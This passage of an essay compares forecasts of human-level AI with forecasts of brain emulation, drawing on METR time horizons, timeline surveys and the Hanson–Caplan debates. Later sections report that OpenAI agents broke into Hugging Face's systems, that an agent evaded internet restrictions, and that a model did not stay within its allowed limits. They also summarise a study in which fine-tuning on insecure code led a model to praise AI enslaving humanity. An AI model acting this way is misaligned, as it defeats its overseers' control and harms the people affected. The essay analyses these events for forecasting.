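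They also distinguished "grind", meaning progress through hard work and money, from insight, which is much harder to predict. They thought emulation was one of the few routes for which anyone had argued convincingly that grind would be enough. Forty years of work on the roundworm make that argument look weaker. Software progress now looks more like grind than it did in 2012, because companies have made much of it by using bigger models and more computing power.

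### Predictions that have come due

Forecasters have since made many of the shorter-term predictions that Armstrong and Sotala wanted. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates for milestones such as winning at poker. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counted six milestones that they had expected too early and six that they had expected too late, mostly by small margins. Twelve errors are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest a consistent bias in either direction.

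Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a larger test from 2025, in which 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals, forecast results on five benchmarks for the end of that year.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
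| Cybench | Security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year of rapid change, though the starting scores make two of them look better than they were. Some forecasters knew that OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters did worst on Cybench, where some ignored the existing trend because the tasks sounded hard.

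The miss on SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Those make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that failed all of them could not have scored above 84%.

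The same forecasters were less accurate on questions other than benchmarks. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half and expected Americans to become much more worried about technology than they did. More important for the arrival date, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected them later. Forecasters could agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores implied for the arrival date.

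### How long a task can a machine finish?

Forecasters most often use a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives software tasks to skilled people and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Other groups' more recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

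Someone can turn these figures into dates with one formula. If a model had a horizon of 16 hours in mid-March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview, and the horizon doubles every *D* days, it reaches a task of *L* hours after

*D* × log₂(*L* ÷ 16) days.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
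|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.4 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| One year | 7.0 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Ten years | 10.3 | September 2028 | September 2031 |

Raising the threshold from a one-month task to a ten-year task delays the predicted date by twenty months at the faster doubling rate and by three years and eight months at the slower one. If the threshold is a one-year task, the two rates give dates about two years apart. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was only 3 hours and 6 minutes, so requiring 80% success would add about seven months at the faster rate and fifteen at the slower, if that horizon grows equally fast.

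These dates assume that the measurements are sound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, moving the dates above by three and a half to eight months. The doubling time might also change if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, but he could not test whether it had.

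A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress depending on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons probably came from crossing this range. Beyond 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is much steadier, which makes extrapolating from 16 hours more reliable.

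METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. The update's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress continued on tasks that a computer can mark automatically.

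Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this difference undermines the forecasts. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI as evidence that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. He also says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the table above gives dates for long, tidy programming tasks, and dates for most research work would be later, with the gap between them widening every month.

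### An index without a finishing line

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any one of them. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch puts the recent rise at 14 points a year. If that trend continues, the best model in September 2027 will score about 181. That forecast may well be accurate, but a score of 181 does not correspond to any known level of human ability.

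Even benchmarks that include a human score don't settle when software reaches human level. On RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts, a model scored 1.13 in 2025, but Epoch AI warned that the tasks are much cleaner than real AI research and that a high score would not show that machines can take over that research. Astra later solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), but this doesn't show that it can do an accountant's job. Epoch concluded that this part of the benchmark could no longer distinguish between the best models.

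Trends can also change speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review of Anthropic's internal data. According to the review, the company's own capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of it comes from using AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check much of this. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that public models alone could still fit a constant pace with one jump. A forecaster who uses only published scores may be assuming a constant rate, as Hanson did, without the data to check it.

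### What the forecasters are dating

Current forecasts put "human level" anywhere from 2028 to the middle of the century, partly because they are forecasts of different events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Progress as fast as technically feasible (stated in August) | Mid-2028 |
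| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" passes a list of set tests | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first "general AI" passes a harder list | None | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most of an expert panel agree that AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The same | The same | 2050 |
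| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every possible task | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 |

The earliest date is for the narrowest event, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the Automated Coder. An AI could meet that definition without being able to run a school or a law firm. Metaculus settles its questions with fixed tests, and the harder list includes the physical task of assembling a model car. The last row comes from Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues, who asked 2,778 published AI researchers about every task, including physical ones.

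The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the definition closest to doing nearly all mental work as well as people. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Combining the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance some years later.

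Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thinks it quite unlikely that more than five years will separate the Automated Coder from AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. Adding five years to Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date gives 2033, seventeen years before the expert panel's median for a less demanding event. The two groups must disagree about how much further AI has to go after it can program.

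The panel may have been too slow to adjust. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, its experts predicted that the best 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This is one bad forecast about one benchmark, and the experts could be right that good benchmark scores will take decades to turn into professional competence.

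The AI Futures Project has its own difficulty with thresholds. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. The project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a threshold of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

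5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, which the project's full model suggests, adds less than four months.

This makes the threshold less important, but the present uplift matters far more. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because the keenest AI users were less likely to take part. With a present uplift of 1.2, the wait rises to 33 months, and with 1.04, to 44 months. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 a lower bound. Much of the evidence for higher values comes from asking employees how much faster they work, and the project suspects that they exaggerate.

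Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that extrapolating horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date. He also thinks progress has been about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario he helped write. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. But he chose the parameters for all three extrapolations himself, and the update admits that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Agreement among the methods is therefore less reassuring than agreement among people who had worked separately.

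Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracked named forecasters and found that only one moved to an earlier date during 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. AI researchers' median for machines outperforming people at every task moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

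80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the leaders of AI companies expect general AI in two to five years. They can see systems that outsiders can't, but they aren't neutral, because they need to raise money. 80,000 Hours notes that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic, and suggests adding a few years to their dates.

### When companies stop training

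These trends depend on companies' choices as well as on what is technically possible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

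OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training evaded restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as saying it paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI gave no date for resuming and said it would first need to be confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

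At a doubling time of 89 days, a two-week pause would leave the time horizon about 10% shorter than it would otherwise have been, which is well within the measurement error. A year-long halt by every leading company would leave it about one-seventeenth as long. In its review of Anthropic, METR saw no sign of a technical obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion. If the conclusion is right, the largest delays in the near future may come from decisions to pause.

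Such decisions are hard to predict from past trends. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Later that month, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Pauses are also more likely when progress is fast, because the incidents that caused this year's pauses involved unusually capable systems. A forecaster who correctly predicts rapid progress may therefore get the date wrong because people respond to that progress by pausing.

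The AI Futures Project deals with this by leaving it out. Since August its dates have explicitly assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, and it acknowledges that its earlier forecasts were unclear on the point. Halstead gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 on that assumption. Someone who sees a 25% chance of a serious slowdown, and thinks it would halve Halstead's figure, should give the event a probability of

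0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.525.

Some forecasts, but not all, depend on whether a company releases its finished model. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only commercially available systems, so a human-level model that a company kept to itself would not meet its definition. An Automated Coder used only inside the company that built it would count from the day the company came to depend on it, even if the public learned of it much later.

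## Predicting what kind of mind arrives

Nobody can predict with much precision when either route will succeed, but people may still be able to predict what the resulting minds will be like. This seems clearly easier for emulations. An emulation starts with the memories, skills and habits of a particular person, so what psychologists and economists have learned about people should apply to it. Engineers have no comparable knowledge to draw on when describing a program that nobody has written yet.

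Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, grouped his predictions by how much they assume. Some, such as larger organisations and more specialised jobs, require only a bigger and richer world. Others apply to any robot, which he defines as a factory-made machine that can replace people in most jobs and whose software its owner can copy. Only the last group depends on emulation. Emulated minds remember being human and have ordinary human personalities, so he expects them to fall in love, argue and gossip.

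The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes a typical prediction from this last group in his review of *The Age of Em* on Slate Star Codex. People's mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so an hour's work lowers it by about 6%, which takes about six minutes to recover. Hanson infers that ems will also need about a tenth of the workday for breaks, and that many of their tasks will last about an hour. This inference wouldn't apply to a program that doesn't get tired.

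Inferences like this depend on the em staying close to the person it was copied from. Hanson assumes that owners can run, copy and make limited tweaks to an emulated brain, but can't take it apart, merge it with another or strip it down to its musical ability. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. The copy must also be faithful to begin with. A generic brain model built from many people's data, which Schons expects to come first, might have human abilities without any particular person's memories or personality.

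### From cheap copies to low wages

Hanson's central economic prediction in *The Age of Em* is that most ems will earn barely enough to pay for the computers they run on.

1. Once one em has learned a job, its owner can make any number of equally skilled copies.
2. Factories can produce the computers to run them quickly and in large numbers.
3. As long as a job pays more than a copy costs, somebody gains by making another copy to do it.
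4. The extra copies compete for the work and push the wage down towards that cost.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the cost has three parts. In symbols, the wage is

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *c*,

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* is the cost of training one em for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies, and *c* is whatever extra payment it takes to get a second productive em to compete.

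Suppose, using invented figures, that hardware costs $5,000 a year, the extra payment is $1,000, and training an em lawyer whose copies each work for one year costs $1 million. A single copy would have to earn $1,006,000 to cover these costs. With a thousand copies, the wage falls to $7,000, and with a million it falls to $6,001. A surgeon who cost five times as much to train would earn $6,005 with a million copies. The higher pay that skilled workers get today would almost disappear. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson adds that employers would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, because lawyers would no longer be the expensive option.

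Hanson is less exact about how low wages would go. A reviewer of Hanson's book, writing on the blog Bayesian Investor, asks whether "near subsistence" means 1% or 50% above the cost of living. In his chapter summaries, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its upkeep, once a thousand scanned people and a thousand useful tweaks are available. Workers could be either comfortable or poor within that range.

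The prediction also requires that enough ems agree to further copying and that they don't band together to keep wages up. The second condition seems doubtful. Hanson expects copies of about a thousand people to earn most of the wages, and only a few of those people may be suited to any one job. Three groups of near-identical minds should find it easier to agree on a wage than three million strangers would.

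But almost none of this reasoning depends on human character. It holds for any worker that an owner can copy, as Hanson's grouping in the 2012 talk makes clear. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies a similar argument to software, although more capital or better technology could offset the fall in wages. Hanson's best-supported prediction is therefore no reason to think emulation is the more predictable route. Any advantage in predictability has to come from predictions that depend on ems being human, like the one about rest breaks.

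### How sure Hanson was

Hanson wrote in the book that he expected at least 30% of future situations to be "usefully informed" by his analysis if his key assumptions held, and at least 5% without assuming that they held. If both figures are exact and the analysis is useless whenever the assumptions fail, the figures imply a one-in-six chance that the assumptions hold. Alexander's review gives the second figure as 10%, which would make the chance one in three.

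Hanson was even less confident of getting everything right. His interviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* cites his odds of doing so as less than one in a thousand.

He later became much more confident. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he put the unconditional chance that the book would be a useful guide at 80%, and offered to bet on it at even odds. He now thought that mental work is so varied that ordinary software would still leave plenty of jobs for ems, whenever they arrived. Even if ems earned only 10% of world income, he thought, the book would still describe their world fairly well. His forecast therefore depended less on the book's assumption that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems appeared.

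The 5% is a share of future situations, while the 80% is the chance that the book as a whole is useful. Nobody could settle the bet as he stated it. It covers a period that starts when ems become as cheap as the median human worker, but he left blank how long the period lasts and what share of income ems must earn. It is also unclear whether he would lose if ems never came.

Hanson's new confidence came from believing that no single team would invent a machine able to do nearly all mental work far better than everyone else. No team has done so. But several companies now sell models that can attempt a very wide range of mental tasks, so the variety of mental work protects ems' jobs less than he supposed.

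### Whom employers would copy

Hanson expects ems to be copies of unusual people. Firms would copy the smartest, most conscientious and most adaptable workers, and he compares the resulting ems to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. If employers chose the top thousand of seven billion people on a single normally distributed trait, each would be more than five standard deviations above the average. Psychologists have hardly any data on people that unusual, so the premise that ems are human supports weaker predictions than it first appears to.

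Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, thinks selection undermines most of the book. On Econlib, he asked why employers, who would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, would not choose the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, he argues that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones because their owners needn't spend anything on frightening them into obedience. He expects ems to start out as slaves because most people, and therefore most legal systems, would not regard them as human.

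On this view, knowing that ems come from human brains doesn't help much in predicting how they will behave. Caplan concluded in Econlib (2016) that "at least 90%" of Hanson's details were wrong, and that no standard academic theory predicts which people employers would copy.

Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that workers have always varied in how hard they work and how much they obey. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we can still understand them by comparing them with people today. He also thought that the best guide to ems would be the most productive people alive, who aren't robot-like and wouldn't work better if tortured. After reading up on the economics of slavery, he wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he still couldn't find a rationale for ems so docile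 that they lacked human personalities.

Hanson's evidence comes from workers who can quit. An employer who bullies a gifted engineer loses her to a competitor, but the owner of an em might face no such risk. Owners may therefore select different traits from those that make free workers productive. But Hanson expects most ems to do office jobs that need judgement and initiative, and people who never question orders are often a bad choice for such jobs. Caplan is right that the result depends on who owns the ems, but he probably goes too far in expecting nearly all of them to be robot-like.

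The two economists also tried to measure their disagreement. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan picked out 23 claims and lowered his estimate of how much was wrong from 90% to 80%. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the claims, mostly because he thought Caplan had misread them or given no verdict. By his count, Caplan rejected 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Six of those 12 rejections came from the premise that ems are robot-like, and without them the figure would be just under a third. These percentages don't measure accuracy, since there are no ems to check the claims against, but they show how much of a detailed forecast can depend on one assumption about character.

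### Peas as large as beets

Hanson pointed to earlier forecasts to show that forecasts of this kind can succeed. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was right about 80% of the time on computing and communications and 50% on other technology. He also praised a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins that described life a century later.

Alexander objected that, apart from Watkins' predictions, Hanson's examples looked only 10 to 30 years ahead, and most predicted simple quantities, not how a whole society would work. He scored Watkins' 28 predictions and found only eight that were even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw telephones that could call anywhere, but he also expected peas as large as beets and an alphabet without C, X or Q. His correct predictions generally described technology slightly beyond what already existed, so they give little support to forecasts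 of the social life of ems.

Watkins' record of eight out of 28, or 29%, is close to the 30% that Hanson first claimed for his own analysis. The two figures measure different things, but Watkins' record fits that cautious claim much better than the later claim of 80%.

Alexander also thought some of the mistakes had a common cause. Watkins expected English to lose three letters because they were inefficient. Hanson often assumes that a more competitive society will adopt more efficient institutions, including the prediction markets he has promoted for decades. In his reply, Hanson took the review as accepting nearly all of the book's main claims and did not defend Watkins.

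### How long an em would stay human

Even a perfectly human em might not stay that way. Alexander expects owners to start editing ems almost immediately. They could give an em the effect of a stimulant in one part of its brain without side effects elsewhere, or reduce its interest in sex. They could also control its reward system, so that it enjoyed whatever it was told to do. Researchers could test each change on thousands of copies and use a backup to restore any that went wrong. Alexander thinks edited ems would soon have so little human character left that predictions about their love lives would be pointless.

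Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that most features of the human mind exist because they are useful. Breaks help even highly motivated workers. A wandering mind helps people find hidden problems and opportunities, and love and sex can help them form and maintain relationships, which also matter at work. He therefore expects competition to repair and adapt these features rather than remove them. He gave the example of Alexander, who holds a demanding job, writes long essays in his free time, and would probably not get more done if he took drugs to stop his mind wandering.

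This is a good argument against crude edits, but subtler ones could still spread. A reader of Hanson's reply pointed out that a company would switch to an em that did the same work with 10% less computing power. In the wage example above, this would cut the hardware cost from $5,000 to $4,500 and save an employer with a million em lawyers $500 million a year. The same competition that makes low wages predictable would also reward any profitable change to the original mind.

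The changes could look very fast from outside. Hanson expects a typical em to run at about a thousand times human speed, so a laboratory of such ems would do about 83 years of research in a calendar month. He expects their whole era to last only a year or two of calendar time. Even if ems kept their human character for what felt to them like centuries, they could lose it within a few calendar months.

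How soon editing starts probably depends on how much neuroscience emulation requires, because the more neuroscientists have to learn before the first em works, the more they will know about changing it. Hanson thinks brains will still be too complex and poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully. This is plausible if engineers can copy a brain without knowing how it works. When one of Caplan's readers suggested that the builders of ems would surely know how to suppress self-awareness, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part for self-awareness that one could remove without breaking the rest. The reader agreed, but could not imagine anyone building ems without first understanding every part of the brain vastly better.

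Slightly different assumptions could also lead to a forecast of minds unlike ours. The Bayesian Investor review suggests that if brains are a little easier to adjust than Hanson assumes, someone might turn emulated bonobos into minds more capable than people.

### Software like the software before it

Hanson had no known kind of mind to start from when predicting software, so in research that Open Philanthropy funded, he took as his baseline that people would build human-level AI by adding more tools much like the ones they already had.

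This baseline suggests a world of many programs from many suppliers, each with a fairly narrow use. It gives little basis for predicting motives, because software such as spreadsheets has none. Hanson expected this narrowness to last because he thought the brain's abilities are tightly integrated, whereas programmers build from separate modules. In his view, modular systems are smaller and quicker to write, but they also become obsolete sooner. For a long time, he wrote, it would take "unrealistically large investments" for other software to match brains at the tasks brains do best. Technology companies' current spending plans suggest that he underestimated how much investors would pay.

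Open Philanthropy funded the work, but Hanson's announcement of the grant quotes its staff as saying that his scenario was not "necessarily the most likely way for future AI development to play out". They expected the data to be useful anyway. One reader of the announcement noted that economists count software as equipment that workers use, whereas human-level software would be more like the workers themselves. The reader argued that a theory based on past software would have to explain how equipment gradually turns into workers.

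### One model, many jobs

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI should be thought of as a growing collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, and that imagining it as a single mind with its own goals had misled people. One service would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually cover every task without any one system having to do everything. Agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps, would be one kind of service among others.

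| Feature | Hanson's baseline | Drexler's services | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Many, with none dominant | Many services that can compete with and check one another | Several large companies, plus models that anyone can download |
| Pace | Steady accumulation | Step-by-step automation of tasks | Frequent releases, usually better than the last |
| Breadth | Many tools with separate uses | Broad ability from combining focused services | Single models that write, translate and program |
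| Main source of ability | Programmers add and improve tools | Research that is itself increasingly automated | General training, largely on human writing, at enormous scale |

Both men were right about the market. Customers can choose among several suppliers, and companies have released their models in stages. Most buyers also pay for particular tasks, much as Drexler expected. He foresaw that programs would learn to predict what people approve of, and developers now use such predictions in training. He also expected broad knowledge of the world to improve narrow services like translation.

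Neither forecast gave reason to expect so much breadth in one system. Companies train one large network on a vast amount of human text, train it further to be useful, and then test it to find out what it can do. The same network can translate French, debug code and plan lessons, rather than each task needing a separate program. Some of its abilities surprise the companies that trained it. In Drexler's scheme, by contrast, designers would decide in advance what each service was for.

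Training on human text has also made software more human in manner than either forecast implied. Large models joke, apologise and argue in recognisably human ways, so knowing some human psychology probably helps to predict what they will do. But an em would have one person's character, whereas a model has learned from the writing of many people, good and bad, and from the characters they invented. It is hard to predict which of these characters the model will imitate after further training.

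### Traits that surprised specialists

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) describe giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They unexpectedly found that the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humanity and expressed admiration for Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

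The researchers used two comparison groups to find the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. So insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. The model seems to have learned something more like "the assistant deceives people" and applied it to everything else.

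Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. They were not giving probabilities, so their answers don't show how badly a forecast would have missed. The team also chose the eight questions, so the 20% is not the rate in ordinary use. Still, these specialists had a description of the training and misjudged how it would change the model's character. Someone trying to predict the motives of human-level software years ahead knows neither the model nor the training.

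Such surprises can improve later forecasts. The team found the effect in other models too, so developers now know to look for it. But humans have had thousands of years to learn how dishonest work affects people. A programmer whose employer made her hide flaws from customers might become cynical or resign, but few managers would worry that she would start praising dictators. They could rely on the same experience to predict how an em copied from her would behave, at least until somebody edited the em.

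OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that companies can misjudge their own models even a few weeks ahead. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits on what it was allowed to do. The second-hand report doesn't establish how often the model overstepped or how serious the consequences were.

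Writers on AI safety had warned for years that capable agents might exceed their instructions, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so the general problem was not a surprise. But a company that plans an October release presumably expects the model to be fit for it. An employer worried that an em might overstep its authority could check how the original person had behaved in earlier jobs. OpenAI's closest equivalent was its experience with earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release that same month.

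## How progress on one route changes the forecast for the other

The arrival dates of human-level software and brain emulation depend on each other, though forecasters usually estimate them separately. Both routes need powerful computers. Discoveries about the brain may help people write better AI, and AI already helps map brains. News about one route can therefore change the forecast for the other, sometimes by decades.

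### The same chips

Cheaper computing brings forward the dates for both human-level software and brain emulation. Computing is the last required technology to arrive in 56% of the successful runs of Sandberg's main emulation model, so a lasting slowdown in chip-making would often delay emulation as well as software.

The chips that AI companies buy are less useful for brain emulation than their advertised speeds suggest. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that an H100's fastest circuits multiply dense tables of numbers, whereas connections between neurons are sparse and irregular. The circuits that can simulate neurons perform about 67 trillion operations a second, roughly a fifteenth of the chip's speed on AI work.

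Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic, as with the simple mouse model. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so a simulation that runs 10,000 steps a second can skip at least 99.9% of the updates if it updates a connection only when a signal arrives. But it still has to store the state of all 170 trillion connections, which is why the memo's central estimate is 20,000 H100s for one emulation.

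The memo forecasts that the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each if the chips did nothing else. If these figures are right, computing power is no longer the main constraint, and cheaper chips would mostly increase the number of emulations without making the first one arrive sooner. It could become the main constraint again if brain models need finer detail than the memo assumes. Anyone running an emulation would also have to outbid AI companies, which could use the same 20,000 chips to run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model.

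### What AI might take from brain research

The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that an emulation project would probably advance AI long before it produced an em, and might never produce one. Some parts of the brain are easier to record, better understood or take less computing power to simulate than others, so researchers will get some of them working years before the rest. If one of those parts contains something that makes brains good at learning, AI developers can use it straight away, while the emulation project still has to get nearly everything else right. On this view, a project that solves anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems helps AI and yields no em.

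The essay calls this harmful because its author expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity by default. A forecaster can accept the claim about dates without sharing that expectation.

If Hanson is right that a brain could be copied without being understood, the argument is weaker, since such a copy might teach AI developers very little. The essay argues that no real project could work this way. Researchers would have to build models of neurons, test them on small pieces of tissue and use machine learning to fill gaps in the data. A method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex. Researchers could leave out the slow molecular changes by which neurons learn, but the result might behave like a person for only about thirty seconds. An emulation needs those learning rules to hold a job, and they are also what AI developers would most want to borrow.

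History gives this argument little support. The 2026 memo sorts twenty major advances in AI by how much they owed to neuroscience. Two owed it a great deal, namely the idea of a neural network and a design for image recognition loosely based on the visual system. Five had a weak connection and thirteen had none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In some of the weak cases, AI may have influenced neuroscience instead. In 1988, Richard Sutton published a method of learning from errors in prediction, nearly a decade before neuroscientists found signs of something similar in the brain's dopamine system.

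The memo uses this history to estimate how much an extra $100 million for emulation research would speed up AI. It attributes 3% of AI progress to neuroscience and assumes the money would buy 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21%, or about 0.8 days for each year until human-level AI. The author also considers a rare breakthrough. If neuroscience had a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saved AI five years, the average saving would be one year per decade, or 10%, an estimate the author thinks is generous.

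The essay concedes that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to neuroscience not having got very far. That is a fair reply, but it leaves the argument with very little direct evidence. The essay's best evidence is Flourish, a company that has raised about $500 million and hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm". Its funding shows that some investors expect brain research to advance AI, though they could be wrong.

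Duettmann and Sandberg reported no consensus among specialists on whether the neuroscience behind emulation would speed up AI. One commenter mostly agreed with the essay but thought that mapping whole brains would do more good than harm. For forecasting, it makes sense to treat brain maps and learning rules differently. A complete mouse connectome should bring the emulation date forward but hardly change the software date. A discovery about how neurons learn could bring both dates forward, and AI developers would probably be able to use it first.

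### AI in the brain laboratory

The evidence that AI speeds up emulation research is much better than the evidence for the reverse. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the computer's tracing. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people. A map of a whole human brain is therefore feasible only if software does nearly all the checking.

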